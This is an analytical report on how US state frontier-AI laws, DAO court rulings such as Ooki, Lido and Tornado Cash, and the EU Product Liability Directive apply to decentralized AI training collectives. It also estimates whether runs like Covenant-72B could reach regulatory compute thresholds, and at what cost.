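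The states impose their heaviest duties only on large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A collective with less revenue than that would not be in this category even if it trained a model with ten times the threshold compute.

An affiliate is a person who controls the developer, is under its control, or has the same owner. Contributors don't gain control of each other by joining a training run, so their revenues would not normally be added together. If Covenant AI were the developer, only its own revenue and that of its affiliates would count.

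Treating the whole group as the developer makes the revenue test less predictable, because the group's revenue could mean either what it earns from the run or everything its members earn from any business. Under the second reading, a single contribution from a large cloud company could push the group over the limit. The laws don't specify which reading applies, but the first seems more sensible, since otherwise a group's duties could depend on the finances of a contributor the other members don't know.

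At March 2026 prices, the whole Bittensor network created tokens worth about $1.2 million a day, or $438 million a year. Even if all 128 subnets were one developer and every new token counted as revenue, its annual revenue would have been below $500 million. It would pass that amount if the price of TAO, Bittensor's token, averaged more than about $380 for a year. An individual subnet receives only a small part of the new tokens.

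The difference in duties is considerable:

| Duty | Frontier developer below the revenue limit | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new model and a way to contact the developer | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
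| Publish summaries of risk assessments | No | Yes |
| Register and name major owners | No | New York and Illinois |
| Hire an independent auditor every year | No | Illinois |
| Face the laws' main civil penalties | No | Yes |

The last row limits the practical effect of the first three. Each state lets its attorney general seek up to $1 million for a violation, rising to $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois, but only from large developers. A smaller collective that failed to report a dangerous incident would break the law without facing these penalties.

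California is a partial exception. It forbids all frontier developers to retaliate against employees who report catastrophic risks, and it lets those employees sue. The protection covers only employees with responsibility for such risks, so it would help a safety engineer at Covenant AI, for example, but not a contributor who noticed something alarming in a run.

The exemption was deliberate. In SB 53's findings, the legislature said it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but acknowledged that these companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risks and that the state may then need further legislation. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027. It could propose a revenue test that can be applied to groups, or a duty that depends on a model's abilities instead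 of its developer's revenue.

Few developers of any kind exceed the compute threshold. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* puts the number of models above it at a handful and gives projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

### Federal law in 2026

Congress did not pass a federal equivalent of these state laws in 2026, so no federal statute makes a collective responsible as the developer of a large model. On September 24, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. It would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce and allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026).

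Other federal laws, such as those on sanctions and fraud, apply to members of a collective as they do to everyone else. They can make individuals liable for particular acts, but they don't define who counts as the model's developer.

No US authority is publicly known to have used an AI law against a decentralized training project or to have questioned a project under such a law. Officials have had little reason to do so under the state laws, because no completed decentralized run has reached their compute threshold.

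## How courts have treated networks without an owner

No court appears to have ruled on a decentralized training run. The closest decisions concern financial services on blockchains, whose defenders also argued that nobody was in charge. Two federal judges in California let lawsuits against groups behind such services go ahead because people evidently ran the groups. An appeals court in New Orleans held that the government could not sanction a piece of software that nobody could change, because it was not property, but a New York jury later convicted one of the software's developers of a crime.

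### Ooki DAO: a lawsuit served through a chat box

*Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) v. Ooki DAO*, decided in 2023 by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, concerned software that let people bet on cryptocurrency prices with borrowed money. Whoever held the software's administrator keys could change the code, suspend trading and move users' deposits. In August 2021 a company called bZeroX handed control of the software to the defendant, a DAO (decentralized autonomous organization), which is a group that governs shared software or funds by token votes. The service kept running and charging fees as before. According to the CFTC, which regulates US derivatives markets, the founders thought a DAO would put the software beyond regulators' reach.

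The CFTC sued the DAO itself in September 2022. The DAO had no office to send the papers to, so the agency submitted them through the help chat on the DAO's website and posted them in its online forum. Judge William Orrick also ordered the agency to serve the two founders, who held tokens. He then ruled that the DAO had received proper notice and that it was an unincorporated association, which is roughly a group of people who join for a common purpose without forming a company. US commodities law applies to associations as well as companies and individuals. He found that the court had jurisdiction because Americans could use the service, token holders had voted while in the United States, and the founders had acted for the DAO there.

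Nobody appeared in court for the DAO, so in June 2023 Orrick entered a default judgment and imposed a penalty of $643,542, the maximum of $214,514 for each of three violations. He also banned the DAO from further violations and ordered its website removed, which he thought might be the only way to make the ban effective. According to the CFTC (2023), the order also covered any company that hosted the site or registered its domain name. The judgment didn't order any particular token holder to pay, but these companies had addresses and could comply.

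Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* points out that a default judgment is a weak precedent. Orrick had to assume that the CFTC's well-founded allegations were true, and he heard objections only from industry groups that weren't parties. The comparison with AI is also limited, because trading platforms of this kind need to register, and Ooki's had not, while training a language model generally requires no license. The case shows how to sue a collective, but a claimant would still have to identify a law that the collective had broken.

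It also left open who belonged to the association. In an earlier settlement with the founders, the CFTC had counted token holders as members once they voted. One of its commissioners, Summer Mersinger, objected that this would discourage voting, even by people who wanted the group to obey the law. The test would also fit Bittensor poorly, because its most powerful participants did not exert their influence through token votes.

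### Lido DAO: when investors become partners

In *Samuels v. Lido DAO*, Chhabria (2024), in the same California court, considered whether individual participants might have to pay a DAO's debts. Lido pools customers' cryptocurrency to earn rewards on Ethereum and keeps 5% of them. The complaint described a business with over 70 employees, about $50 million a year in fees and three founders out of the court's reach. Andrew Samuels had bought about 132 Lido tokens on an exchange in 2023 and sold them at a loss. He argued that they were unregistered securities and sued the DAO and four investment firms that held large numbers of the tokens.

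A proposal on Lido's forum, *Appoint Entity to Respond to Pending Class Action Litigation Against Lido DAO*, noted that staying out of court hadn't helped Ooki and suggested that a company called Dolphin CL respond to the suit. Dolphin argued that Lido was only software, which anyone could copy and run. Judge Vince Chhabria replied that the plaintiff, Samuels, was suing the people who ran one particular copy and who had allegedly voted on decisions, kept a treasury and hired staff.

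Under California law, two or more people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership, "whether or not the persons intend to form a partnership". Chhabria held that Samuels had plausibly described one. What mattered for each investor was whether it had taken part, or arranged to take part, in running the business:

- Paradigm bought 10% of the tokens and allegedly helped guide Lido's development.
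- Andreessen Horowitz paid $70 million and announced that it would participate in governance.
- Dragonfly paid $25 million, then used its votes to approve a sale of more tokens to itself. Chhabria called this a closer call.
- Robot Ventures allegedly bought tokens and had useful expertise, but Samuels described no part that it had played in governance. Chhabria dismissed the claim against it.

General partners are jointly and severally liable, so a claimant can demand the whole debt from any of them. Suppose four people run a training contest as equal partners without a company, and a court awards $4 million against them. If the partnership has no assets, the claimant can collect the full $4 million from the richest partner, who would then have to seek $1 million from each of the others. Partners who join later are not personally liable for earlier debts.

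In an earlier case, users sued for negligence after a theft from the trading software that Ooki DAO later ran. The San Diego judge went further than Chhabria later did, allowing them to argue that token holders in general were partners. Patton Sullivan Brodehl's *The "DAO Jungle" Chronicles* treats the Lido decision as a similar ruling, but Samuels claimed only that the large, active holders were partners. The crypto news site DL News reported critics' warnings that under Chhabria's approach even a forum post could make someone liable. That seems exaggerated, since he dismissed the claims against Robot Ventures even though it had invested.

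Both judges were deciding only whether the claims could proceed and had not established the facts. Chhabria left the question of who belonged to the Lido partnership to later evidence. The latest news on Law360's case page, *Samuels v. Lido DAO et al* (2023), is from January 2025, when a law firm asked to help lead the suit. No ruling on whether the investors were partners appears to have been published since then.

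For AI training, the decision matters most when no company is responsible for a training run. Prime Intellect and Nous are corporations, so their investors normally risk only the money they put in. Paradigm has been in both situations, as a defendant in the Lido case and as an investor in Nous. Teutonic has no known company, and its organizers look more like potential partners. So does a large token holder who directs the work, as Jacob Steeves did after Covenant AI left. Whether they jointly own a business would depend on agreements and payments that are not public.

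Ordinary contributors resemble suppliers more than partners, because they get tokens for their work but have no say in the business and own no part of it. California law makes a similar distinction, usually treating a share of profits as a sign of partnership unless it is payment for services.

### Tornado Cash: software that nobody can change

Tornado Cash is a set of programs on Ethereum that hides where cryptocurrency came from. Someone deposits, for example, 100 ether (Ethereum's currency) in a shared pool and receives a password. Anyone with the password can later withdraw 100 ether to a different account. If many people use the pool, outsiders can't tell which deposit belongs to which withdrawal. Some people used the pools for lawful purposes, such as donating privately to Ukraine, while North Korean hackers used them to launder stolen money.

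In 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, including 37 smart contracts, prohibiting Americans from using them. Six users challenged the decision. *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (Willett, 2024) distinguishes between mutable smart contracts, which somebody can still change, and immutable ones, which nobody can change or remove, including the people who wrote them. The developers of Tornado Cash could originally update the pools, but gave up this power in 2020 in a procedure with more than 1,100 participants. At least 20 of the contracts were immutable.

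The relevant law allows the president to block property in which a foreign person has an interest. The court reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and that nobody owns a program that nobody can control or keep others from using. *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer* notes that the judges did not defer to the Treasury's broader definition of property. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

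The decision was narrow. It covered only Tornado Cash's immutable contracts, not its mutable parts, which included the register of middlemen who processed withdrawals for a fee. The law firm BCLP points out that many DAOs keep some control over their networks, so the same reasoning might not protect them. The court was also interpreting a single sanctions law, which Congress could change.

### Which parts of a training project are immutable

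A training run is very hard to make immutable, because somebody has to supply data, fix errors and adjust the settings, as Covenant AI did several times. The networks underneath can change too. Two of three keyholders can replace Bittensor's rules, and it isn't publicly known who can upgrade Psyche's coordinator program. If Nous proved that nobody can upgrade it, a court might treat that program like a Tornado Cash pool, but that treatment would not cover the machines, the training data or the people who choose a model.

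Published weights are a closer match, because once enough people have copied them, nobody can take them all back or stop others from using them. But the comparison is imperfect:

- Anyone can modify their own copy of the weights, while nobody can alter the Tornado Cash pools.
- The publisher controls the official download page and can release a new version.
- Covenant-72B and Teutonic-I come with licenses, and someone who grants a license is normally claiming to have rights in the work. It is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights at all.

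A network that keeps its weights secret, as Pluralis proposes, would have a weaker argument because it would exclude people who don't pay, and the power to exclude others is a typical feature of property.

The distinction gives operators an incentive to give up the power to correct dangerous faults, because keeping it is evidence of control and giving it up lets them argue that there is nothing left to control. Giving up that power may make the model or network less safe. However, the decision to do so is itself an act by an identifiable person, and a court could examine whether it was reasonable.

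### Roman Storm: a developer on trial

The appeals court's decision protected the pools from sanctions but did not shield the people who had built a business around them. Federal prosecutors in New York charged Roman Storm, one of Tornado Cash's developers, with conspiring to launder money, evade sanctions and operate an unlicensed money transmitting business. They emphasized the parts of the project that he and his colleagues could still influence, such as the website, and argued that he had profited while knowing criminals used the service. The defense said he had written privacy software and could not control what strangers did with it.

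On August 6, 2025, after a four-week trial, the jury convicted Storm of the licensing charge but could not agree on the other two, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Storm asked Judge Katherine Polk Failla to acquit him anyway, and she heard arguments in April 2026, according to DL News' *Roman Storm defends Tornado Cash operation as judge weighs acquittal*. Prosecutors want to retry him on the two undecided charges. Failla had not ruled on his request by late August, when she moved the retrial to April 26, 2027, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026). The conviction is not secure enough to support broad conclusions about developers.

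The closest AI equivalent to Storm would be a run operator who keeps offering a service after learning that people use the model for crimes. Someone who only writes training software is a much weaker match. The comparison is also limited because money transmission has its own licensing law, and the jury could not agree on whether Storm had joined in his users' laundering.

In an earlier civil case before the same judge, *Risley v. Universal Navigation Inc* (Failla, 2023), buyers of fraudulent tokens could not find the sellers, so they sued developers of the exchange software they had used and investors in it. Failla dismissed their claims. Chhabria compares the suit to blaming the New York Stock Exchange for fraud by a listed company. If someone else misuses a general-purpose model, its developer could make a similar argument, though it would help less if the model itself was faulty.

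### Legal forms that give a network a body

A group can avoid accidentally becoming a partnership by choosing a legal form. Since July 2024, Wyoming has offered one designed for blockchain networks, the decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association (DUNA). A DUNA can own property, sign contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. Its members are not liable for its debts merely because they are members, but they remain liable for their own wrongdoing.

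A DUNA needs at least 100 members and a common nonprofit purpose. It may run a business and pay members reasonable amounts for their work, but it can't distribute profits to them. Training collectives could have trouble meeting these conditions. Covenant-72B had at least 70 known contributor identities, which might not be enough unless token holders also joined. A DUNA could probably pay contributors for computing, but Pluralis's idea of a model whose contributors own it and share its income would be harder to fit into a nonprofit. A limited liability company might suit that idea better, and Wyoming has had a version for DAOs since 2021.

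Registering an entity is not enough if it has no real power. Lido's founders had set up companies to run a website, but those companies disclaimed control of the DAO in their own documents, so Judge Chhabria did not accept them as a substitute for a partnership. A training network's entity would need authority over the important parts of the network, such as the upgrade keys, the main validator and the account that publishes the weights.

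An entity also helps an injured person only if it has money or insurance to pay the claim. If a DUNA has neither, claimants can sue it but won't be able to collect, and it still protects the members who might otherwise have had to pay.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The cases so far concern financial rules, but a model could also injure someone. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for defects even if the manufacturer was not careless. It is due to apply to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. The models described so far came out earlier, so the directive would cover only later releases or substantially modified versions.

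A claimant has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused harm. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, or the loss of data not used professionally. Financial loss on its own doesn't count. If a manufacturer refuses a court order to disclose evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. If a case is too technically complex for the claimant to prove, the court can also presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, as long as this is likely.

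The directive excludes free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. Posting it in a public repository does not by itself make the activity commercial. The activity is commercial if the supplier charges a price or collects personal data in return for the software, except when the data is collected for purposes such as improving security.

Suppose a collective releases open weights, and a company uses them in a health app that injures a user by recommending a dangerous dose of a medicine. The company can be liable as the app's manufacturer. A noncommercial collective is not liable under the directive for the component it supplied. If the release was part of a business and the model was defective, its developer could be liable too, and the user could claim the full amount from either.

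Token payments put Bittensor projects somewhere between these cases, much as they do under the AI Act. A court could see such a project as a business that gives away its product for promotion, or as research with an unusual source of funding. It is also unclear whether model weights count as a product. The directive treats AI systems as products but excludes mere information, such as the content of a digital file. A file of weights does nothing until other software runs it, so its publisher could argue that it released only information. That argument would be weaker if the download were a complete, ready-to-use model.

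### Who could be liable for what

The rules lead to different results depending on a person's role in the collective:

| Role | Liability as a partner | Liability for its own acts | Manufacturer under the EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run operator | Plausible if several people run a business together without a company | Possible if it ignores a danger it could prevent | Likely if the release is commercial |
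| Validator | Plausible if it helps steer the business; weak if it only applies set rules | Possible if it knowingly accepts a harmful update | Unlikely |
| Contributor | Unlikely without a say in the business | Possible for sabotage or for knowingly helping a crime | Unlikely for supplying computing alone |
| Token holder | Depends on size and activity | Unlikely for just holding tokens | Unlikely |
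| Publisher of weights | Unlikely unless it also helps run the business | Possible if it knowingly helps a crime | Likely if it markets the model under its own name |

One person can have several of these roles. For example, a Teutonic contestant who wins a duel is a contributor, and also becomes a publisher if they sell the winning model under a different name.

Contributors have a strong defense against claims based on their own conduct, because they may not know what the model will be able to do. Even the run operator learns much of this only after training. A Covenant-72B contributor supplied about one in 17 of the updates in a round, and a Pluralis-8B contributor saw only one section of the model. A plaintiff would have difficulty showing that such a person could have foreseen a particular injury, or that their share of the work caused it.

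Not having known is a much weaker defense for a partner, who can owe the partnership's debts without having known about the act that led to them. Contributors who want a vote on how a collective spends its money or trains its next model therefore take on a risk that paid suppliers avoid, unless the collective has a legal form that protects them. A contributor can also lose this defense during a run, for example by joining to train a general language model and keeping their machine connected after learning that the operator is preparing it to break into computers.

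## Whether collectives could reach the compute thresholds

Covenant-72B, the largest decentralized training run with a known total, used about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. A collective would need 21 times as much compute to reach 10^25 FLOP, where the EU presumes systemic risk, and 208 times as much to reach 10^26, where the three US state laws begin to apply. Renting the chips to reach 10^25 would cost roughly $35 million to $50 million, which looks affordable for a well-funded project. Reaching 10^26 would cost about ten times as much, and no collective has an obvious way to pay for it. But developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same compute, so a collective might build a powerful model while staying far below both thresholds.

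### The distance from each run to the thresholds

The last two columns show how many times larger each run would have to be.

| Run | Training ended | FLOP | To reach 10^25 | To reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orion-100B (one company, rented chips) | 2026 | 6.6 × 10^20 | 15,000 times | 150,000 times |
| Pluralis-8B | June 2026 | 3.1 × 10^22 | 320 times | 3,200 times |
| INTELLECT-1 | November 2024 | 6 × 10^22 | 170 times | 1,700 times |
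| Consilience (version tested) | 2025 | 2.9 × 10^23 | 35 times | 350 times |
| Covenant-72B | Early 2026 | 4.8 × 10^23 | 21 times | 208 times |
| Teutonic-I | August 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Marin 535B (single cluster) | November 2026 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 4 times | 40 times |

Covenant-72B's compute total covers only accepted updates, which came from 16.9 of the 24.4 active contributors in an average round. If the other contributors trained just as much, the whole network used about 6.9 × 10^23 FLOP, or about a fifteenth of 10^25. The rejected work still cost money, but it probably wouldn't count toward the EU total because it never became part of the model.

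Marin 535B is a useful comparison because its developers worked very openly but used one cluster. The Marin project began at Stanford University in 2024, and the nonprofit Open Athena now employs its full-time engineers. The developers publish their code, data recipe and training logs during a run. A foundation set up by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife Lori donated the compute for this model, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026).

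*Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that the gift consisted of 768 Nvidia GB200 chips and that the model finished pretraining on 18 trillion tokens on November 5, 2026. Only 23 billion of its 535 billion parameters are active for each token, so the usual formula gives 6 × 23 billion × 18 trillion, or about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The project had planned to use slightly more text and about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, according to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026). Marin therefore used about five times as much compute as Covenant-72B, but only about a quarter of the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

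### Epoch AI's trend and its ceilings

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the compute used in decentralized training had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year. The leading companies' training runs were about a thousand times larger and had been growing fivefold a year. If both rates continued, decentralized runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Because the thresholds are fixed, a collective could cross them long before it caught up with the leading companies.

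Epoch AI doubts that the growth can continue for that long, because collectives would have to gather an enormous number of chips. It uses three comparisons to judge how many they might get:

- **Volunteers.** At Folding@home's peak speed of 2.43 × 10^18 operations per second, a network could do about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, twice the EU threshold and a fifth of the US one.
- **Token rewards.** Bitcoin's network runs on equipment worth about $30 billion. The same money would buy an AI data center drawing about a gigawatt, which could carry out a training run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP.
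- **Idle chips.** The world had AI chips equivalent to 15.7 million Nvidia H100s, and the largest single data centers held less than 2% of them. Many of the others may stand idle for long periods, but Epoch AI thinks a collective could get hold of only a fraction.

If the Folding@home figure is the machines' theoretical maximum speed, it overstates what they would achieve in practice. At 30% of that speed, the rate Epoch AI assumes for a large data center, the network would perform only 6 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, which is below the EU threshold. The Bitcoin comparison is weaker still because Bitcoin's specialized machines can't train language models. It shows only how much equipment strangers will buy to earn a token.

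Epoch AI concludes from the first two comparisons that decentralized runs could become 50 to 5,000 times larger and that their rapid growth could last another three to six years. These estimates are inconsistent, because at 20-fold growth a year, a 50-fold increase takes 16 months and a 5,000-fold increase takes less than three years. Those increases would take three to six years if growth were about fourfold a year.

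### No larger run since Covenant-72B

Events have already tested the trend's prediction. TAO Daily's *Templar (SN3) Completes Pre-Training of Covenant72B* had reported by early February 2026 that the run was over. With 20-fold growth each year from then, somebody should have completed a decentralized run of almost 6 × 10^24 FLOP by December 2026, and a collective would cross 10^25 in early 2027 and 10^26 near the end of that year.

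No known run has come close to the thresholds. Pluralis-8B and Pluralis-13B were far smaller than Covenant-72B, and Orion-100B was a two-day test. Teutonic-I's total compute could exceed Covenant-72B's if it includes what probably went into the underlying Qwen model, but Alibaba supplied that compute, not the contestants. The trillion-parameter run that Jacob Steeves promised for the same subnet does not appear to have started.

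Growth had already slowed before this pause. Covenant-72B came about 15 months after INTELLECT-1 and used eight times as much compute, a growth rate of roughly fivefold a year. Much of the earlier growth was from a very low base, when volunteers were training models with a few million parameters. At fivefold a year from February 2026, a collective would reach 10^25 in early 2028 and 10^26 in mid-2029. Even at this slower rate, a run would have reached about 1.8 × 10^24 by December 2026.

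Ten months without a record is only moderate evidence, because a single project can raise the record a long way. Nous's original plan for Consilience, at 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, would have brought the record most of the way back to the 20-fold trend. But the two companies that ran the largest projects before Covenant-72B have turned to other work, and Covenant AI has left the network that paid its contributors. Forecasting from the past growth rate means assuming that someone with a much larger budget will replace them.

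### How fast Covenant-72B trained

The cost of a larger run depends on how much work a contributor actually gets done. The settings that Lidin and colleagues published are enough to calculate this for Covenant-72B. Each round consisted of 20 minutes of training and 70 seconds of communication:

tokens per round = 30 steps × 192 passages × 2,048 tokens × 16.9 contributors ≈ 199 million

rounds = 1.1 trillion tokens ÷ 199 million ≈ 5,500

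training time = 5,500 × 21.2 minutes ≈ 81 days

speed = 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP ÷ 81 days ≈ 7 × 10^16 FLOP per second

The run took longer than 81 days on the calendar. Covenant AI launched it on September 12, 2025, so it may have lasted almost five months. The difference could come from pauses, failed rounds or periods with few contributors. If the run lasted five months, its average speed including interruptions was only about 4 × 10^16 FLOP per second.

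Epoch AI puts the same network's speed in December 2025 at 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second, about 13 times the speed calculated here. It calls this figure "effective throughput" but doesn't explain how it calculated it. The figure may be based on the chips' theoretical speed. Nvidia rates a B200 at about 4.5 × 10^15 operations per second for 8-bit arithmetic, so 24.4 contributors with eight chips each would have a combined rated speed of 8.8 × 10^17. Real training reaches only part of a chip's rated speed, and Covenant-72B may not have used 8-bit arithmetic.

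Epoch AI's other estimates fit the lower number better. The low end of its range for how much the largest networks could grow is 30-fold, a figure that appears to come from Folding@home. Dividing Folding@home's speed by 30 gives 8 × 10^16, close to the speed derived from the paper. Epoch AI puts the network at about 300 times slower than a leading data center, but at the derived speed it would be more than 4,000 times slower.

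Decentralized training looks better in the comparison with Marin. Marin used 768 chips for about eleven weeks, so each averaged roughly 5 × 10^14 FLOP per second, the same as the 135 or so chips behind Covenant-72B's accepted updates. The rates may match partly because models like Marin's, which use only some of their parameters at a time, make it harder to keep chips fully busy. Still, Marin used more total compute almost entirely because it had nearly six times as many chips, and the slow connections between Covenant-72B's contributors explain little of the difference.

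### What a larger run would need

Reaching 10^25 FLOP in 100 days requires about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP per second. A Covenant-72B contributor with eight B200s managed about 4 × 10^15 over a whole round, including the time spent communicating. Renting such a server cost about $50 an hour in mid-2026, according to Cruz. At that price, the runs compare as follows:

| | Covenant-72B | 10^25 in 100 days | 10^26 in 100 days |
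|---|---|---|---|
| Contributors whose updates enter the model | 17 | 290 | 2,900 |
| Chips | 135 | 2,300 | 23,000 |
| Rental cost | $1.6 million | $35 million | $350 million |
| Cost including rejected contributors, in the same proportion | $2.4 million | $50 million | $500 million |

These are probably low estimates, because Covenant-72B's method would not work unchanged with 290 contributors. Every contributor downloads every accepted update, each about 2 gigabytes. Downloading 290 of them over a 4-gigabit-per-second connection would take 19 minutes, almost as long as the training window. The chips would then be idle for nearly half of each round unless the operator lengthened the window, overlapped downloading with training, or had a server average the updates and send out one result. Using a server would make the run more dependent on whoever controlled the server.

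A model trained with that much compute may also be too large for contributors' servers. A collective could reach 10^25 FLOP by training a 72-billion-parameter model on 23 trillion tokens, but developers more often increase model size and training data together, which here would mean about 330 billion parameters and 5 trillion tokens. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter to hold the parameters, gradients and optimizer state, or 5.3 terabytes for this model. That is several times the memory of eight B200 GPUs, so contributors would need larger servers, or the operator would have to choose a training method that splits the model across servers.

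Cruz argues that splitting the model works better than averaging whole copies, which he says brings diminishing returns "beyond a couple dozen nodes". In his cost comparison, one complete copy of Orion-100B ran on 16 older A100 chips, which together cost as little as $20 an hour, compared with $50 for a Covenant-72B server. This makes it cheaper to take part, especially since a single chip costs only $1.25 an hour, but the A100s are slower. At Orion's reported speed, including synchronization time, 10^25 FLOP would cost about $38 million, slightly more than with Covenant-72B's hardware.

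Orion's successors might cost less if they used interruptible machines, which cloud companies can take back at short notice. Cruz says these are available at discounts of up to 90%. If a run used only these machines, all at the full discount, 10^25 FLOP would cost about $4 million. Finishing in 100 days would take more than 12,000 A100s, however, and Macrocosmos has not tried using that many machines or doing a large run on interruptible ones.

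### Who would pay

Bittensor pays its contributors in tokens, so whether it could support a large run depends first on its budget. If a 100-day run cost contributors $35 million, they would need to receive $350,000 a day to break even. Contributors usually get 41% of a subnet's emissions, so the subnet doing the run would need about $850,000 a day. By Maymin's estimate, that is about 70% of the network's emissions at March 2026 prices. If rejected contributors are included, the subnet would need all of the network's emissions. A run of 10^26 FLOP would need seven to ten times the network's emissions.

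Contributors may accept less than the rental price if they own their chips or expect the tokens to rise in value. The budget can also grow quickly because its dollar value depends on the price of TAO, so a successful run can help finance the next. BlockEden.xyz (2026) reports that TAO rose from $180 to above $332 as news of Covenant-72B spread, and that the value of Templar's subnet passed $550 million.

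But a subnet's market value is only the latest token price multiplied by the number of tokens. To pay their cloud bills, contributors have to find buyers for their tokens. Templar's token lost about 60% of its value in April after Sam Dare accused Steeves and sold about $10 million of subnet tokens. Contributors to a 10^25 FLOP run might have to sell three times that amount in 100 days. They could spread out their sales, but they would still need a steady supply of investors who expected the model to make money.

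Venture capital looks more promising for the lower threshold. Nous raised $50 million in 2025 and Prime Intellect $130 million in 2026, so either could have paid for a run of 10^25 FLOP, though not one of 10^26. But a company that can pay for the chips has less reason to use strangers' machines. It can rent one cluster, as Prime Intellect did for INTELLECT-3, and then it avoids paying for rejected work and can train a larger model without sending updates over slow connections. Decentralized training could still make sense for such a company if scattered chips were much cheaper than a cluster, as Macrocosmos is trying to show.

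Donors face the same choice. At Cruz's price for B200s, renting as many chips as Marin used would have cost about $9 million for eleven weeks, more than five times the equivalent cost for Covenant-72B. The Huang Foundation gave this computing power to a project with a single cluster and a nonprofit to run it.

Volunteers need no payment for hardware they already own. Each of the 60 or so volunteer machines in Pluralis-8B contributed an estimated 6.6 × 10^13 FLOP per second, so a run of 10^25 FLOP would need around 17,500 such machines working continuously for 100 days. If each machine drew 400 watts and electricity cost 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, each volunteer would spend $144 on electricity, which is not much for a hobby.

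Folding@home had 40 times as many volunteers, but it was running medical research during a pandemic, and many of its volunteers would not have had a good enough graphics card or connection to take part in a training run. Pluralis received requests to join from only 612 internet addresses. A popular cause might attract enough people to reach 10^25, since a volunteer's expenses are small. For 10^26 the same calculation gives 175,000 suitable machines, and nothing like that has been done in AI training.

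### Compute that adds no capability

Inefficiencies in decentralized training affect the FLOP total differently. Idle chips cost money but add nothing to the total. If contributors' updates combine poorly, the chips perform more operations to reach the same result, which raises the total.

DiLoCo can lose efficiency because each copy's weights change in a slightly different direction between exchanges, and some of those changes cancel out in the average. The copies also learn some of the same things, and where they do, averaging 300 copies improves the model little more than averaging 20.

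Epoch AI estimated that training with eight copies of a model reduces effective compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase in copies reduced it by another factor of 1.5, the effective compute of a run with 290 contributors would fall by a factor of three. Its 10^25 FLOP would then produce a model about as good as one from a conventional run of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is not far above Marin's total. This extrapolation is crude because no completed run has averaged the work of hundreds of full copies, and the real loss could be much smaller or larger.

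The efficiency loss from decentralized training seems modest at small scale. Epoch AI calculated that INTELLECT-1 would score about 98 on its general index of AI capabilities. Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a conventional model from around the same time, scored about the same and used a similar amount of compute. The comparison is imperfect because the Qwen model was built mainly for programming, but a threefold loss would probably have shown up in the scores.

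The EU's presumption of systemic risk depends on total training compute, whether or not the training was efficient. An inefficient collective could therefore pass 10^25 FLOP and fall under the systemic-risk rules with a weaker model than one a company trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The company's model would not be presumed to pose systemic risk, though the Commission could still designate it. Collectives do have an incentive to avoid wasting compute, because they pay for it.

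### More capability from less compute

Better training methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, and this effect is much larger than any loss from decentralization. Ho and colleagues found that the pretraining compute needed fell about threefold a year from 2012 to 2023. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the AI safety nonprofit MIRI, estimates a rate of 16-fold to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025, based on models that reached a given test score with less training compute than any before them. This rate is higher partly because it includes improvements in post-training. Some of the gain may also come from training on text that stronger models wrote.

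If such a rate continued, a collective could reach the abilities that take 10^26 FLOP today without growing. Covenant-72B's total compute would be enough after almost five years at threefold a year, just under two years at 16-fold, or 16 months at 60-fold. The collective would need to know the improved methods, and the leading companies keep many of theirs secret. Marin publishes its methods, so collectives can copy those.

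In September 2026 the AI company Magic matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, one of the strongest open-weight base models, with about 50 times less compute. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports using around half as much compute as OpenAI used to pretrain GPT-3, which works out to about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. That is a third of the compute used for Covenant-72B, which in Clark's comparison matched a Meta model from 2023. Magic puts the cost at about $500,000, roughly the same price per operation as the estimates above assume for Covenant-72B. A second model, trained with ten times the compute, outperformed every publicly available base model.

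Magic measured how well its models predict unseen code, research papers and solutions to math problems. These tests cover only pretraining, so they don't show how useful the models would be as finished assistants. Even the second model took only about a sixth of 10^25 FLOP. A collective of Covenant-72B's size would have had enough compute to train the first, if it had known how.

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The figure comes from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. According to posts on the forum LessWrong, the compute figure includes reinforcement learning, and some of the models below 10^26 FLOP advanced the frontier.

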